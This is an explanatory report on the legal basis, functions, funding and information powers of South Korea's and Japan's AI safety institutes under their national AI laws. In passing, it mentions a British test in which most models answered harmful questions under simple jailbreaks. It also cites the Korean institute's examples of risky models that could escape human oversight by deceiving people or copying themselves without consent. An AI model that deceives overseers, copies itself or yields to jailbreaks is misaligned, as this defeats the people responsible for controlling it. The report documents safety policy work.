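# The legal basis of the AI safety institutes in South Korea's and Japan's AI laws

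## What would give an AI safety institute a footing in law?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and helps to write standards for them. South Korea and Japan each opened one in 2024 by government decision, and each country's parliament later passed a general law on AI. South Korea's law, the AI Basic Act (Act No. 20676), has been in force since 22 January 2026. Most of Japan's law, the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), took effect on 4 June 2025. Article 12 of the Korean law deals with the country's institute, while the Japanese law does not mention Japan's. A law can give such a body other things besides a mention, and some of them may be more useful.

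### What the institutes do, and why governments wanted them

Most of the institutes' work relates to safety evaluations. Staff give a model tasks in a dangerous field, such as hacking or making biological weapons, to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) studied the British, American and Japanese institutes and sorted their functions into research, standards and cooperation, all of which support the testing.

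*해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a Korean survey of foreign institutes, describes an early British test of five unnamed language models from May 2024. Several models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as PhD-level experts. Most also answered plainly harmful questions when testers used simple jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The American institute gathered more than 200 companies, universities and research bodies into a consortium to work on test methods and guidance. Japan's institute, J-AISI, compared the terms in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in an American risk management framework, to make the two easier to use together.

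The institutes also work with each other. The American and British governments agreed in April 2024 to share information, exchange staff and test a model jointly. An international network of institutes followed. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) gives 21 and 22 November 2024 as the dates of the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, for experts from nine countries and the European Union.

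The institutes grew out of two summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. They were concerned partly because nobody fully understood what these models could do. Araujo and colleagues also argue for a separate body because, although sector regulators can deal with AI in their own fields, the most advanced models change quickly and governments are far behind. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan set up J-AISI on 14 February 2024.

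South Korea announced its plan in May 2024, around the time of the second summit, which it hosted in Seoul with Britain. Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister, said the institute would open inside ETRI, an electronics and telecommunications research institute, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute, Korea AISI, opened that November, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

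### Institutes first, laws afterwards

South Korea and Japan both set up their institutes by administrative creation, in which a government or minister establishes a body under general powers without waiting for parliament to pass an act that names it. The main advantage is speed. Britain, which used the same method, launched a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, renamed it in September and turned it into an institute by November.

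Relying on a government decision is also a weakness, because a later decision can rename, merge or close the institute. Such a decision can also only arrange the state's own affairs. To place a new duty on a private company, the Korean or Japanese government needs an act of parliament, or a decree authorised by such an act.

The table shows the order of events. Its information on South Korea's law comes from a law firm's guide, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Its information on Japan's law comes from the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* and from the act itself, in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025).

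| Date | Country | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2024 | Japan | J-AISI opens | 유 and colleagues |
| November 2024 | South Korea | Korea AISI opens | Stimson Center |
| 26 December 2024 | South Korea | National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | DLA Piper |
| 21 January 2025 | South Korea | Promulgation of the AI Basic Act | DLA Piper |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Parliament passes the AI Promotion Act | Cabinet Office |
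| 4 June 2025 | Japan | Promulgation; Chapters 1 and 2 take effect | Japanese Law Translation |
| By early September 2025 | Japan | Deadline for Chapters 3 and 4 to take effect | Japanese Law Translation |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act takes effect | DLA Piper |

South Korea's AI law and its safety institute took shape at almost the same time. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the law back to a first bill in July 2020. Lawmakers later merged 19 bills into one, which passed its main committee on 26 November 2024, the same month that Korea AISI opened. They were therefore providing for a body that the government had already announced. In Japan, J-AISI had been operating for 15 months when parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, so timing cannot explain why the Act does not name it.

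South Korea has since amended its law. The amending act (No. 21311) came into force in stages, on 22 January and 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Its changes include a legal basis for "AI research institutes", which universities and companies may set up with the approval of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry). These institutes are separate from Korea AISI, which keeps its own article in the ministry's list of headings (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

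### Three tests

There are three questions to ask of any law that might support an institute.

An AI safety institute has a statutory basis if an act names it or provides for its existence. Some acts create a body, some require a minister to set one up, and some only allow a minister to do so. All of these count, but in the last case the minister can decide not to have one.

If an act lists the institute's functions, the government has to go back to parliament to remove one. Otherwise, the decision that founded the institute sets its functions, and a later decision can change them.

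An act can give an institute a footing in law by granting the institute itself an information power, which is a legal power to require a company to supply documents, data or access to a model, with a sanction for refusal. This power matters a good deal for an institute whose main work is testing other people's models. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers among the traits the early institutes share. They also report a worry that closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. The two points are probably connected, because an institute that cannot demand access has to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it.

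A body can pass some of these tests and fail others. Japan's Gender Equality Council has both a statutory basis and a list of functions, because the third chapter of the Basic Act for a Gender-Equal Society, which Ehime Prefecture reproduces as *男女共同参画社会基本法* (1999), creates the council and lists its tasks. However, the council has no information power over companies. It can only make requests of private firms, which can decline without penalty.

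### How to read the provisions

The first thing to check is the verb in the act, because "shall" gives a minister a duty and "may" gives a choice. Summaries are not reliable on this point. In the OECD's entry, South Korea's science minister "may" draw up an AI plan every three years, but in Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), the minister must do so. Only the wording of the act can settle such a disagreement, and this is also true for any article on an institute.

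An institute's legal footing also depends on which powers it holds itself. In South Korea, according to DLA Piper, the science minister can investigate suspected breaches of certain duties in the AI Basic Act and order a company to stop or correct them. An institute under the ministry might help with the technical side of an investigation, but the power would still belong to the minister. Korean law lets a ministry transfer specified tasks to another institution, which is called entrustment, but only where a statute permits it. Showing that an institute has been entrusted with a task therefore requires finding both the statutory permission and the actual transfer.

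A Korean company that ignores a correction order risks a fine of up to KRW 30 million, or about US$21,000. Japan's act contains no penalty for businesses or citizens, so the difference between their duties is small in practice. Businesses that develop or use AI "must" cooperate with government measures under Article 7, whereas citizens need only endeavour to do so under Article 8. FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the duty on businesses as one of effort too, which is weaker than the wording of Article 7.

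### Framework acts and the rules below them

South Korea's law is of a type familiar in both countries. Korean and Japanese share the same word for it, written 基本法 in Chinese characters and literally translated as "basic act". Some translators prefer "framework act". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) uses that term, following the guidelines of a Korean legislation institute.

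A basic act sets the aims and direction of policy in an important field. *「基本法」とは*, a note from Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT), explains that it has the same formal force as any other act. A typical basic act has general provisions, a chapter of basic measures and a chapter on plans, and it often creates a high-level body to push the policy forward. It rarely affects people's rights and duties directly. Most of it consists of exhortations and "programme provisions", which commit the state to a policy without giving anyone an enforceable right. Concrete rights and duties, and the means to secure them, belong in specific acts, according to *基本法と個別法の性格について* (2010), by a Japanese government council on disability policy (障がい者制度改革推進会議). Park's *기본법의 입법모델연구* (2006) found much the same pattern in South Korea, which by then had 43 basic acts.

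Neither AI law fully fits the description of a basic act. South Korea's has the title of one but goes further than most, since it places duties on companies and backs some of them with fines. Japan's does not have the word "basic" in its title, so it is not a basic act by the infrastructure ministry's definition. FPF nevertheless calls it a "fundamental law", which is understandable because the chapter headings in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) follow the usual order of a basic act: general provisions, basic measures, a plan and a headquarters.

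AI laws commonly provide for a high-level body, and both of these do. South Korea has a national AI committee under the President, and Japan has the AI Strategic Headquarters under the Prime Minister. Such laws do not usually provide for a technical institute at a lower level, so Japan's omission of J-AISI is less odd than it first looks, and South Korea's decision to include an institute in Article 12 is more unusual.

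South Korea's act leaves much of the detail to lower-ranking rules. The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree, ranks next and fills in what the act delegates to it. Notices from the science ministry rank below the decree and deal with technical criteria, and guidelines rank below the notices. For example, the act imposes safety duties for the largest models, and the draft decree that the ministry released on 8 September 2025 set the amount of training computation above which those duties apply. The draft left further criteria to a ministerial notice, as Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports. Guidelines help companies comply but do not bind them by themselves. A government agency published a set of guidelines on the day the act took effect.

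South Korea also has an AI plan, which is not part of this hierarchy. The current one, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028 and sets government policy in twelve fields, from computing infrastructure to defence. It guides ministries and creates no duties for companies.

The instruments under Japan's AI Promotion Act are cabinet orders, the basic plan and guidelines, and they carry less legal weight than South Korea's. Article 28 allows cabinet orders only on further matters that concern the AI Strategic Headquarters, so the cabinet cannot use it to add duties for companies. Under Article 18, the headquarters drafts the basic plan, and the Prime Minister seeks a cabinet decision on it and then publishes it. Under Article 13, the state is to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, with no penalty for companies that ignore them.

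An institute's tasks can appear at any of these ranks. A task in a plan or a guideline gives the institute work to do, and perhaps a claim on the budget, but no statutory basis. A decree or cabinet order can give the institute power over companies only if the act above it allows this.

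## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act say about its AI Safety Institute?

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act gives Korea AISI a purpose, six functions and a possible source of funding. It allows but does not require the science minister to have such an institute, and it has no rules on the institute's director or independence. This is partly because Korea AISI was already operating when the law passed.

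### The institute before the law

Lee Jong-ho gave a fairly general reason for the institute when he announced it in May 2024. According to Daum, he said that language models could produce medical devices, chatbots and deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell the good applications from the bad. Korea AISI opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that more than 40 guests from companies, universities and research institutes attended the opening, including the chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT.

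Kim Myung-joo, the first director, said the institute would develop ways to assess AI risks and to prevent or reduce them. He also called it a "collaborative institution" that would help Korean AI companies with risks that make them less competitive abroad. According to *AI Safety Research Director*, Asia Business Daily's January 2025 interview with Kim, the institute's first project was a risk management system that it was building with LG and others to find hidden risks in AI and prepare countermeasures. Parliament had passed the AI Basic Act by then, but Article 12 would not take effect for another year. Until then, the institute's only legal basis was the government's decision to set it up.

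ETRI's *Organization* lists Korea AISI among its own units, alongside laboratories for subjects such as AI computing and telecommunications. Korea AISI's *Organization* shows a director, a research support section and three specialist sections. The policy section also handles national security and work with foreign institutes. The framework section classifies risks and develops evaluations, and the research section does more fundamental work. The page doesn't give staff numbers or a budget.

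### "Establish" or "operate"?

English-language accounts of Article 12 differ on whether it establishes the AI safety institute or only permits it. The introduction to CSET's translation says the law establishes an AI safety research institute. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a review by a Washington technology think tank, also says Article 12 establishes the institute, under the science ministry. When the act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) referred to the "establishment" of a system that included the institute. If these accounts are right, parliament created the institute, or at least required it. However, a more detailed paraphrase by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), says the minister "may establish" the institute.

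The Korean article most likely provides that the minister "may operate" the institute. The Stimson Center writes that the act asks the minister to "establish, designate, or operate" the AI Policy Center, the institute and the national AI committee. In the Vietnamese paraphrase, the act establishes the committee and the minister designates the Center, which leaves "operate" for the institute. DLA Piper also writes that the act lays a legal foundation for the institute's "operations" and makes the minister responsible for its "operation". This is an inference from summaries, and only the Korean text can confirm it.

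"May operate" would suit the circumstances better than "may establish". The National Assembly passed the act a month after Korea AISI opened, so nobody needed permission to create it. "May establish" might also require the minister to take a formal step to create an institute under the act, whereas the ministry might be able to carry on with its existing unit under "may operate".

The word "may" in Article 12 matters more than the verb that follows it. The Vietnamese paraphrase is a fairly good guide here because it distinguishes "may" from "shall". For example, in it the minister must draw up an AI plan every three years, which ITIF also describes as a requirement. If the paraphrase is also right about Article 12, a future minister could stop running the institute without asking parliament, even though the article would remain in the act.

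The national AI committee is more secure than the institute, because the act requires the government to have a committee but not an institute. The OECD credits the act with providing the legal basis for both bodies, which already existed when it was passed; the committee began work in September 2024. But according to the Vietnamese paraphrase, the act itself places the committee under the President, who chairs it, and limits it to 45 members.

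### The purpose and the six functions

Under Article 12, the institute's purpose is to ensure "AI safety". In the Vietnamese paraphrase, this means protecting people's lives, bodies and property from potential AI risks while maintaining the basis for trust in an "AI society", the act's term for a society that creates value through AI. The definition is broad and is not limited to the most advanced models.

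The Korea AI Safety Institute has chosen a narrower focus. Its *AI Safety Assessment* describes its subject as risks from advanced AI that need national-level management. Its examples are models that could help someone make or acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without consent.

The table pairs the six functions in the Vietnamese paraphrase with the closest matches in the institute's descriptions of its work. These descriptions come from the page on assessment, the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy*, and its *AI Safety Research*.

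| Function in Article 12 | Kind of work | Closest match in Korea AISI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Define and analyse risks to AI safety | Research | Identifies and classifies risks that need national management |
| Conduct policy research on AI safety | Research | Analyses safety standards and governance in major countries and international organisations |
| Study standards and methods for assessing AI safety | Research on testing | Develops indicators, standards and methods with companies and universities |
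| Research AI safety technologies and standardisation | Research | Develops safety technologies and studies future risks |
| Promote international exchange and cooperation | Cooperation | Works with foreign institutes; helps to draft and review summit agreements |
| Support the safe operation of AI systems | Support | Advises companies on international evaluations, certification and foreign rules |

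Most of the six functions are research, and none expressly covers testing a particular company's product. The function on assessment comes closest, but it concerns standards and methods for testing. In practice the difference may be small, because researchers can hardly develop a test without trying it on some models. Korea AISI can presumably also test a commercial model if the company agrees. But a company that objected could fairly point out that Article 12 does not list product testing among the institute's tasks.

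The institute describes its evaluation work similarly. It lists "AI safety evaluation" among its main tasks, but explains that it supports evaluation by building datasets and tools. If an AI technology could pose serious risks, the institute develops and shares an evaluation framework for the model. None of this commits the institute to testing each new model before or after release.

Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, from January 2026, makes the role sound stronger by describing the institute as overseeing assessments of safety and trust. Overseeing implies some authority over assessments that others carry out, and the six functions do not give the institute any. ITIF seems to read Article 12 more narrowly, since it wants parliament to amend it so that the institute can evaluate AI systems already in use.

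Other articles of the act deal with checks on products. Article 30 covers support for verification and certification, which DLA Piper describes as help for organisations that verify and certify AI themselves. Article 32 gives companies safety duties for the largest models. The institute's function of supporting the safe operation of AI systems could be useful for both, but it is vaguely worded. It would cover advice to a company that asked for help, and perhaps technical work for the ministry.

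Some of Korea AISI's activities are harder to place in the list. Its policy staff study weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and work on countermeasures, which is probably a form of risk analysis. They also assess AI's effects on the economy, society, employment and the environment. These assessments go well beyond safety as Article 12 describes it and look more like work for the AI Policy Center in Article 11.

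### Money and governance

Article 12 also provides that the government "may" fund the institute's operation and activities, according to the Vietnamese paraphrase. This has some practical value because it gives the government clear authority to pay for an institute that sits inside a research organisation outside the ministry, but it does not guarantee a budget. ITIF puts the government's total AI spending for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025, and Article 12 reserves none of this for the institute.

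Neither ITIF's summary nor the Vietnamese paraphrase mentions any provision making the institute a legal person, which could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. As a unit of ETRI, Korea AISI presumably does these things through its parent. It therefore depends on both the ministry that operates it and the research institute that houses it.

Article 12 has no rules on the institute's director. It could have protected the post by specifying who appoints the director, for how long, and on what grounds the government may dismiss them. Kim Myung-joo took up the post before the act became law, and Article 12 does not appear to regulate his appointment or any successor's.

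The article also does not separate the institute from the ministry, which could create a conflict of interest. According to DLA Piper, the science minister coordinates AI policy, enforces the act and is responsible for operating the institute. The act also gives the ministry a large role in promoting the Korean AI industry. If Korea AISI found a serious fault in a leading Korean model, it would be reporting to a ministry with an interest in that model's success. There is no evidence that the ministry has suppressed a finding, but Article 12 would not stop it from doing so.

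The drafters did consider impartiality for the national AI committee. The headings in Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), which cover the act as first passed, include an article on excluding, challenging and recusing committee members. The drafters may have seen less need for such rules in Article 12 because the committee decides policy, while the institute mainly does research. That reasoning would be weaker if the institute's evaluations began to influence which models companies could sell.

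Article 12 contains no duty to publish. Article 13, which covers support for AI technology and its safe use, requires the government to make the results of supported projects public, but allows it to delay release or charge fees where necessary to protect developers. Korea AISI has a project to collect and share information on the capabilities of AI models, safety incidents and ways to reduce risks, but it could end this project or withhold an awkward result without breaching Article 12.

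Korea AISI's links to the national AI committee also rest on practice rather than on the Act. The institute says it works with a "Safety and Trust Subcommittee" on policy and institutional improvements. The committee has since changed its name, and ITIF's September 2025 list of its eight subcommittees includes none with "safety" or "trust" in the title. Another subcommittee may have taken over the subject. Article 12 does not give the institute a place on any of them, so the government can change this relationship as it likes.

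### The Enforcement Decree and the ETRI unit

The Enforcement Decree (No. 36053), which took effect with the act on 22 January 2026, would be the natural place for rules on how the institute works, but published summaries of it focus on companies. The Stimson Center describes a draft of 34 provisions and highlights labels for AI-generated content and assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights. DLA Piper describes similar subjects in the final version, along with a procedure for companies to ask whether their system counts as "high-impact", the act's category for AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

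The government amended the decree on 20 July 2026 (Decree No. 36506) to fill in the details of that year's changes to the act. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the draft included a wider definition of groups who struggle to use AI and a system for confirming which AI products public buyers should consider first. Neither affects Korea AISI, but this is only weak evidence that the decree doesn't affect the institute, because law firms write for companies and have little reason to report a rule on a research institute's internal organisation.

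It is also unclear whether any legal instrument connects Article 12 to the unit in ETRI. DLA Piper and the Stimson Center both treat Korea AISI as the Article 12 institute, but neither cites an order or notice that designates the unit. Such an order or notice might not be necessary if the article lets the minister "operate" an institute, since the ministry could keep running the one it had. It would matter more if the minister had to "establish" an institute under the act.

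The summaries of Article 12 refer to a safety institute under the science ministry and do not mention ETRI. If the article itself does not mention ETRI either, the minister could probably move the role to another research organisation without amending the act. The act would then protect the idea of a national safety institute more than the staff and laboratories that now make up Korea AISI.

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry used administrative rules to change the purpose of the act's duties on companies without going back to parliament. The original law aimed to protect the people whom an AI system affects. In Park's view, the rules shifted this towards protecting users, including businesses that build AI into their own services. Park's argument concerns duties on companies, but the ministry could use the same method for any details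 of the institute that the act leaves to a decree.

### Article 11 and the missing AI Policy Center

Article 11 has much the same structure as Article 12. According to the Vietnamese paraphrase, the minister "may designate" an AI Policy Center to work on policy and international norms. The Center's functions are to:

- provide expertise for the three-year AI plan and for other AI policies
- study how the spread of AI affects society, the economy, culture and daily life
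- analyse trends, forecast social change and research the laws that may be needed
- carry out tasks that other laws or the heads of state agencies assign to it.

ITIF adds that a presidential decree sets the details of the Center's designation and operation. Designation normally means choosing an existing organisation and giving it official status, so a formal decision should identify the Center. That would remove the kind of doubt that surrounds the ETRI unit. Under the two articles, the Center is to advise on AI policy as a whole and on the social effects of AI, while the institute concentrates on risks and on ways to assess and reduce them.

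In July 2026, the Stimson Center published a critique of the act by Seungmin Helen Lee. Lee mainly criticizes the unclear definition of "high-impact" AI, the burden on companies, weak protection for users and low fines. Lee also writes that preparations for the act in 2025 "were insufficient". The ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline for a draft Enforcement Decree, and the establishment of the AI Policy Center "remains unaddressed". This criticism largely does not apply to Korea AISI because, as Lee points out, it had opened before the act became law.

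Lee's account suggests that an article that only permits a body does little by itself to create it. Articles 11 and 12 both give the minister a choice, and both became law on the same day. Almost 18 months later, South Korea had a safety institute, which the government had decided to create in 2024, but still had no policy center. Lee writes that the act "called for" the center, but if the Vietnamese paraphrase is correct, the minister had no legal duty to designate one.

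Korea AISI may be doing part of the Center's work in the meantime. Its assessments of how AI affects employment and society overlap closely with the studies that Article 11 assigns to the Center, and it also helps develop national policy. The overlap could also be left over from plans made before the act. If the minister designates a center, the two bodies will need to agree on who does this work, and Article 12 gives Korea AISI no strong claim to it.

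### The 2026 amendment and the other "AI institutes"

Parliament amended the AI Basic Act before it took effect. Shin & Kim dates the vote to 30 December 2025 and DLA Piper to 31 December. Digital Today reported that the vote was on a Tuesday, which supports the earlier date. The amending act (No. 21311) was promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the original act came into force.

The amendment mostly concerns the AI industry and access to AI. According to Digital Today, it requires public bodies to give AI products priority consideration when buying goods and services. Officials who buy these products do not have to compensate their institution for resulting losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The amendment also allows new funds for AI start-ups, supports people who have difficulty using or affording AI, and strengthens the national AI committee, now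 called the National AI Strategy Committee.

Digital Today also reported that the changes "create a basis for establishing and operating an AI institute". The amendment's new articles on research bodies are separate from Article 12, though a reader could easily take "an AI institute" to mean Korea AISI, which was the government's best-known AI institute and was due to gain a legal basis that same month. The headings in Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) list the new articles as Article 22-2, on establishing and supporting AI research institutes, and Article 22-3, on research institutions for "securing AI technology". The hyphenated numbers show that parliament inserted them after Article 22 without renumbering the rest of the act.

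Articles 22-2 and 22-3 are in the act's chapter on technology and industry, while Article 12 is in the chapter on how the government organises its AI policy. The institutes that universities and companies may now set up develop AI, whereas Korea AISI studies its dangers. A company laboratory with a legal basis in Article 22-2 might produce a model that Korea AISI later wants to examine.

The two institutes' names are even more alike in Korean than in English. The bilingual headings in Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) give 인공지능안전연구소 for Article 12 and 인공지능연구소 for Article 22-2. The only difference is 안전 ("safety"), which is easy to leave out of a translation or headline.

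The date of the vote is the best way to tell which institute a news report is about. Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* covers the vote of 26 December 2024 and mentions a legal basis for the safety research institute, which is Article 12. Reports on the December 2025 vote that mention a basis for an "AI institute" refer to the research institutes in the new articles. Reports from January 2026 need more careful reading because the original act and the first part of the amendment took effect on the same day.

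The amendment probably did not change Article 12. The article has the same number and title in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's headings before and after the amendment, and the summaries by Digital Today, DLA Piper and Shin & Kim do not mention any change to the safety institute. The wording could have changed slightly under the same heading, but a new function or power would probably have attracted comment. The later headings also list an amending act from 1 October 2025 (No. 21065), which left Article 12's title unchanged.

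The July 2026 changes consisted of the parts of Act No. 21311 that parliament had delayed and the amended Enforcement Decree, with no new amending act. Further amendments may follow, since Park reports that the government's AI Action Plan calls for changes to the AI Basic Act. The flaws Park identifies concern how the act divides responsibility between companies that develop AI and those that use it in their services, not the safety institute.

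## Can South Korea's institute require companies to hand over information or models?

Korea AISI cannot require companies to hand over information or models; it can only ask. The AI Basic Act gives the power to require information to the science minister. None of the accounts cited below, which come from law firms, journalists and industry groups, mentions a power for the institute to demand a document or a model, though they describe the act and its lower-ranking rules in some detail. The institute may see some of what companies send to the ministry, but only if the ministry chooses to share it.

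Information about an AI model or service can reach the state in five main ways. The table draws on Shin & Kim's February 2026 note on the act and on comments from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. BSA (2025) covers the draft Enforcement Decree, and BSA (2026) covers a draft notice about the safety duties.

| Route | What the company supplies | Who receives it | Is it compulsory? |
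|---|---|---|---|
| Article 32: safety results | Results of its risk assessment and of setting up a risk management system | Science minister | Yes, for the largest models, if they meet two further conditions |
| Draft notice under Article 32: incident reports | Three reports on each safety incident | Science ministry | Only if the ministry adopts the notice |
| Article 33: confirmation of "high-impact" status | A description of the service and supporting documents | Science minister | No, the company chooses whether to ask |
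| Article 40: investigation | Documents, and entry to its offices | Science ministry | Yes, after a suspected breach or a complaint |
| Support desk | Questions about how to comply | Advisers at the ministry's desk | No, and the company can stay anonymous |

Companies have used the support desk far more than the other voluntary route. The desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the duty to tell users about AI and label its output, according to ETNews's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). The ministry had received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system was high-impact, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). The state is unlikely to learn much from either route about what an advanced model can do.

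### The safety duties in Article 32

Article 32 requires some companies to report on a model even if the ministry has not requested it. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the AI, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must then submit their own results to the science minister. Neither Shin & Kim nor BSA describes any duty to submit the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to let outside testers use the model.

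The duties depend on how much computation went into training. The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. This is a running total over the whole of training and not a speed, although BSA's 2025 comments gloss it as operations per second. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

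Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. By this rule, a model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

According to Shin & Kim, Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree sets two conditions besides the computation threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. The AI must use the most advanced technology, and there must be a risk that it will affect people's fundamental rights widely and seriously. BSA's version of the risk condition also includes life and physical safety. All three conditions must hold, so a company whose model passes the threshold could still have no duty to the minister.

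The two further conditions leave much open to dispute. In 2025, BSA asked for a procedure that would let a company submit test results and technical documents to show that its model did not pose a serious risk, which suggests that the draft decree had no such procedure. In its 2026 comments, BSA lists all three conditions but later treats any AI above the computation threshold as covered. This inconsistency may just be loose drafting, or it may reflect how companies expect the rule to work in practice.

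BSA would prefer to drop the computation threshold. It argues that training computation does not track risk directly, and that the government would have to keep updating the figure as technology changes. ITIF similarly criticizes the act's "blunt regulatory triggers". They are right that a smaller model can be dangerous and a larger one fairly harmless. But without the threshold, companies would probably find it harder to tell whether they had to report, because they can estimate training computation before release but may not know whether the ministry will consider a model "most advanced" or its risks "serious".

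### The January guidelines and the August draft notice

The ministry published its guidelines on the safety duties on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*, they explain how to decide whether a system is covered and who is responsible for it. They also cover risk assessment, monitoring and incident response. Companies are to submit their results to the "competent authority", which under Article 32 is the science minister. The summary mentions no role for Korea AISI in receiving or reviewing these results, although Article 12 lists studying safety assessment methods among its functions.

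The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Baker Botts reports that an earlier draft described several ways to measure training computation: a theoretical estimate, statistical methods and hardware logs. Without these methods, the ministry would have little to check a company's figure against.

A ministerial notice would have more force. The third paragraph of Article 32 leaves the practical details of the safety duties to one, and the ministry had a draft open for comment in August 2026. BSA's comments describe a three-step procedure for a company whose AI causes a safety incident:

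- It must report the incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it.
- It must report its first response within seven days of that initial report.
- It must report the outcome within 15 days of the initial report, including the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat.

These reports could be more useful to the state than the regular safety results, because they would describe real failures soon after they happened. They would all go to the science ministry. BSA's comments on the draft do not mention Korea AISI. This is only indirect evidence that companies would not have to send the reports there too, but BSA objects to much else in the draft and would probably have commented if companies had to send sensitive reports to a second body.

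BSA mainly asked the ministry to wait. In March 2026 the ministry had set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to consider improvements to the act. BSA, which is a member, expects the group to consider whether the computation threshold is still suitable and who should bear the duties. It argued that a binding notice would settle these questions too early, and that companies might have to rebuild their reporting systems after the act changed. The concern about cost is reasonable, but waiting would leave the most serious incidents without binding deadlines until the study group and parliament had finished.

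BSA also objected to how the draft treats companies that modify someone else's model. The draft counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. A company whose substantial change brings an AI within Article 32 takes on all of the article's duties. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If the other conditions for Article 32 also hold, the second company must assess risks from the original training, about which it may know very little, while the original developer has no duties under the article.

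BSA wants the second company to be responsible only for the risks its own changes create. That seems fair, but the problem is probably rarer than BSA suggests. Routine fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so it would push a model over the threshold only if the model was already very close. The draft also lets companies leave out computation that did not materially improve the AI's performance, although BSA points out that the draft does not define material improvement.

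The remaining objections concern incident reporting. The draft's definition of a safety incident includes a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that becomes real because of a fault in the AI. BSA notes that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of expression, so a company might have to report fairly minor errors. It also warns that companies might assess fewer risks so that they have less to report. It proposes limiting the duty to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major damage to property.

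BSA also considers the deadlines too short, and compares them with the general 15-day limit in the EU and California. The comparison is a little uneven, because both of those laws set shorter limits for some grave cases and South Korea's 24-hour report appears to be only a first alert. BSA's complaint about the final report is stronger, since a company may not be able to find the cause of a complex failure in 15 days.

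It is also unclear who has to report when one company builds a model and another puts it into a service. The developer may not hear about an accident unless the other company tells it. According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November 2026 that the act does not make clear who has which duties and lacks adequate procedures for establishing responsibility when an AI system acts directly and causes an accident.

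There is no clear evidence that the ministry has adopted the notice. Until it does, the three deadlines are only a proposal. Article 32 itself contains the duty to submit safety results, so that duty does not depend on the notice.

### Investigations under Article 40

Article 40 is the strongest information power in the act. It lets the science ministry demand material from a company and send officials to its offices to examine records. According to BSA's 2025 comments, the ministry can do this when it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, and a report or complaint from outside can start the process. The duties are:

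- labelling AI-generated content, under Article 31(2) and (3)
- the safety duties, under Article 32(1) and (2)
- the duties on high-impact AI, under Article 34(1).

This list appears to cover submitting safety results as well as doing the safety work, because the only other paragraph of Article 32 that BSA describes leaves details to the notice. A company that fails to submit required results therefore gives the ministry a reason to investigate.

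The list also limits what the ministry can investigate. Suppose officials wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model fell below the computation threshold and nobody used it in a high-impact field, only the labelling duties would apply, and these have nothing to do with weapons. The ministry would have to ask the company to cooperate, just as Korea AISI would.

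Article 40 probably would not allow the ministry to obtain a model. The accounts of the article refer to documents, materials and visits, and none mentions copying a model or running new tests on it. "Material" could well include a company's own test results and incident records. A company could reasonably argue that the term does not include the model's weights, and that the purpose of an investigation is to find out whether a breach has occurred.

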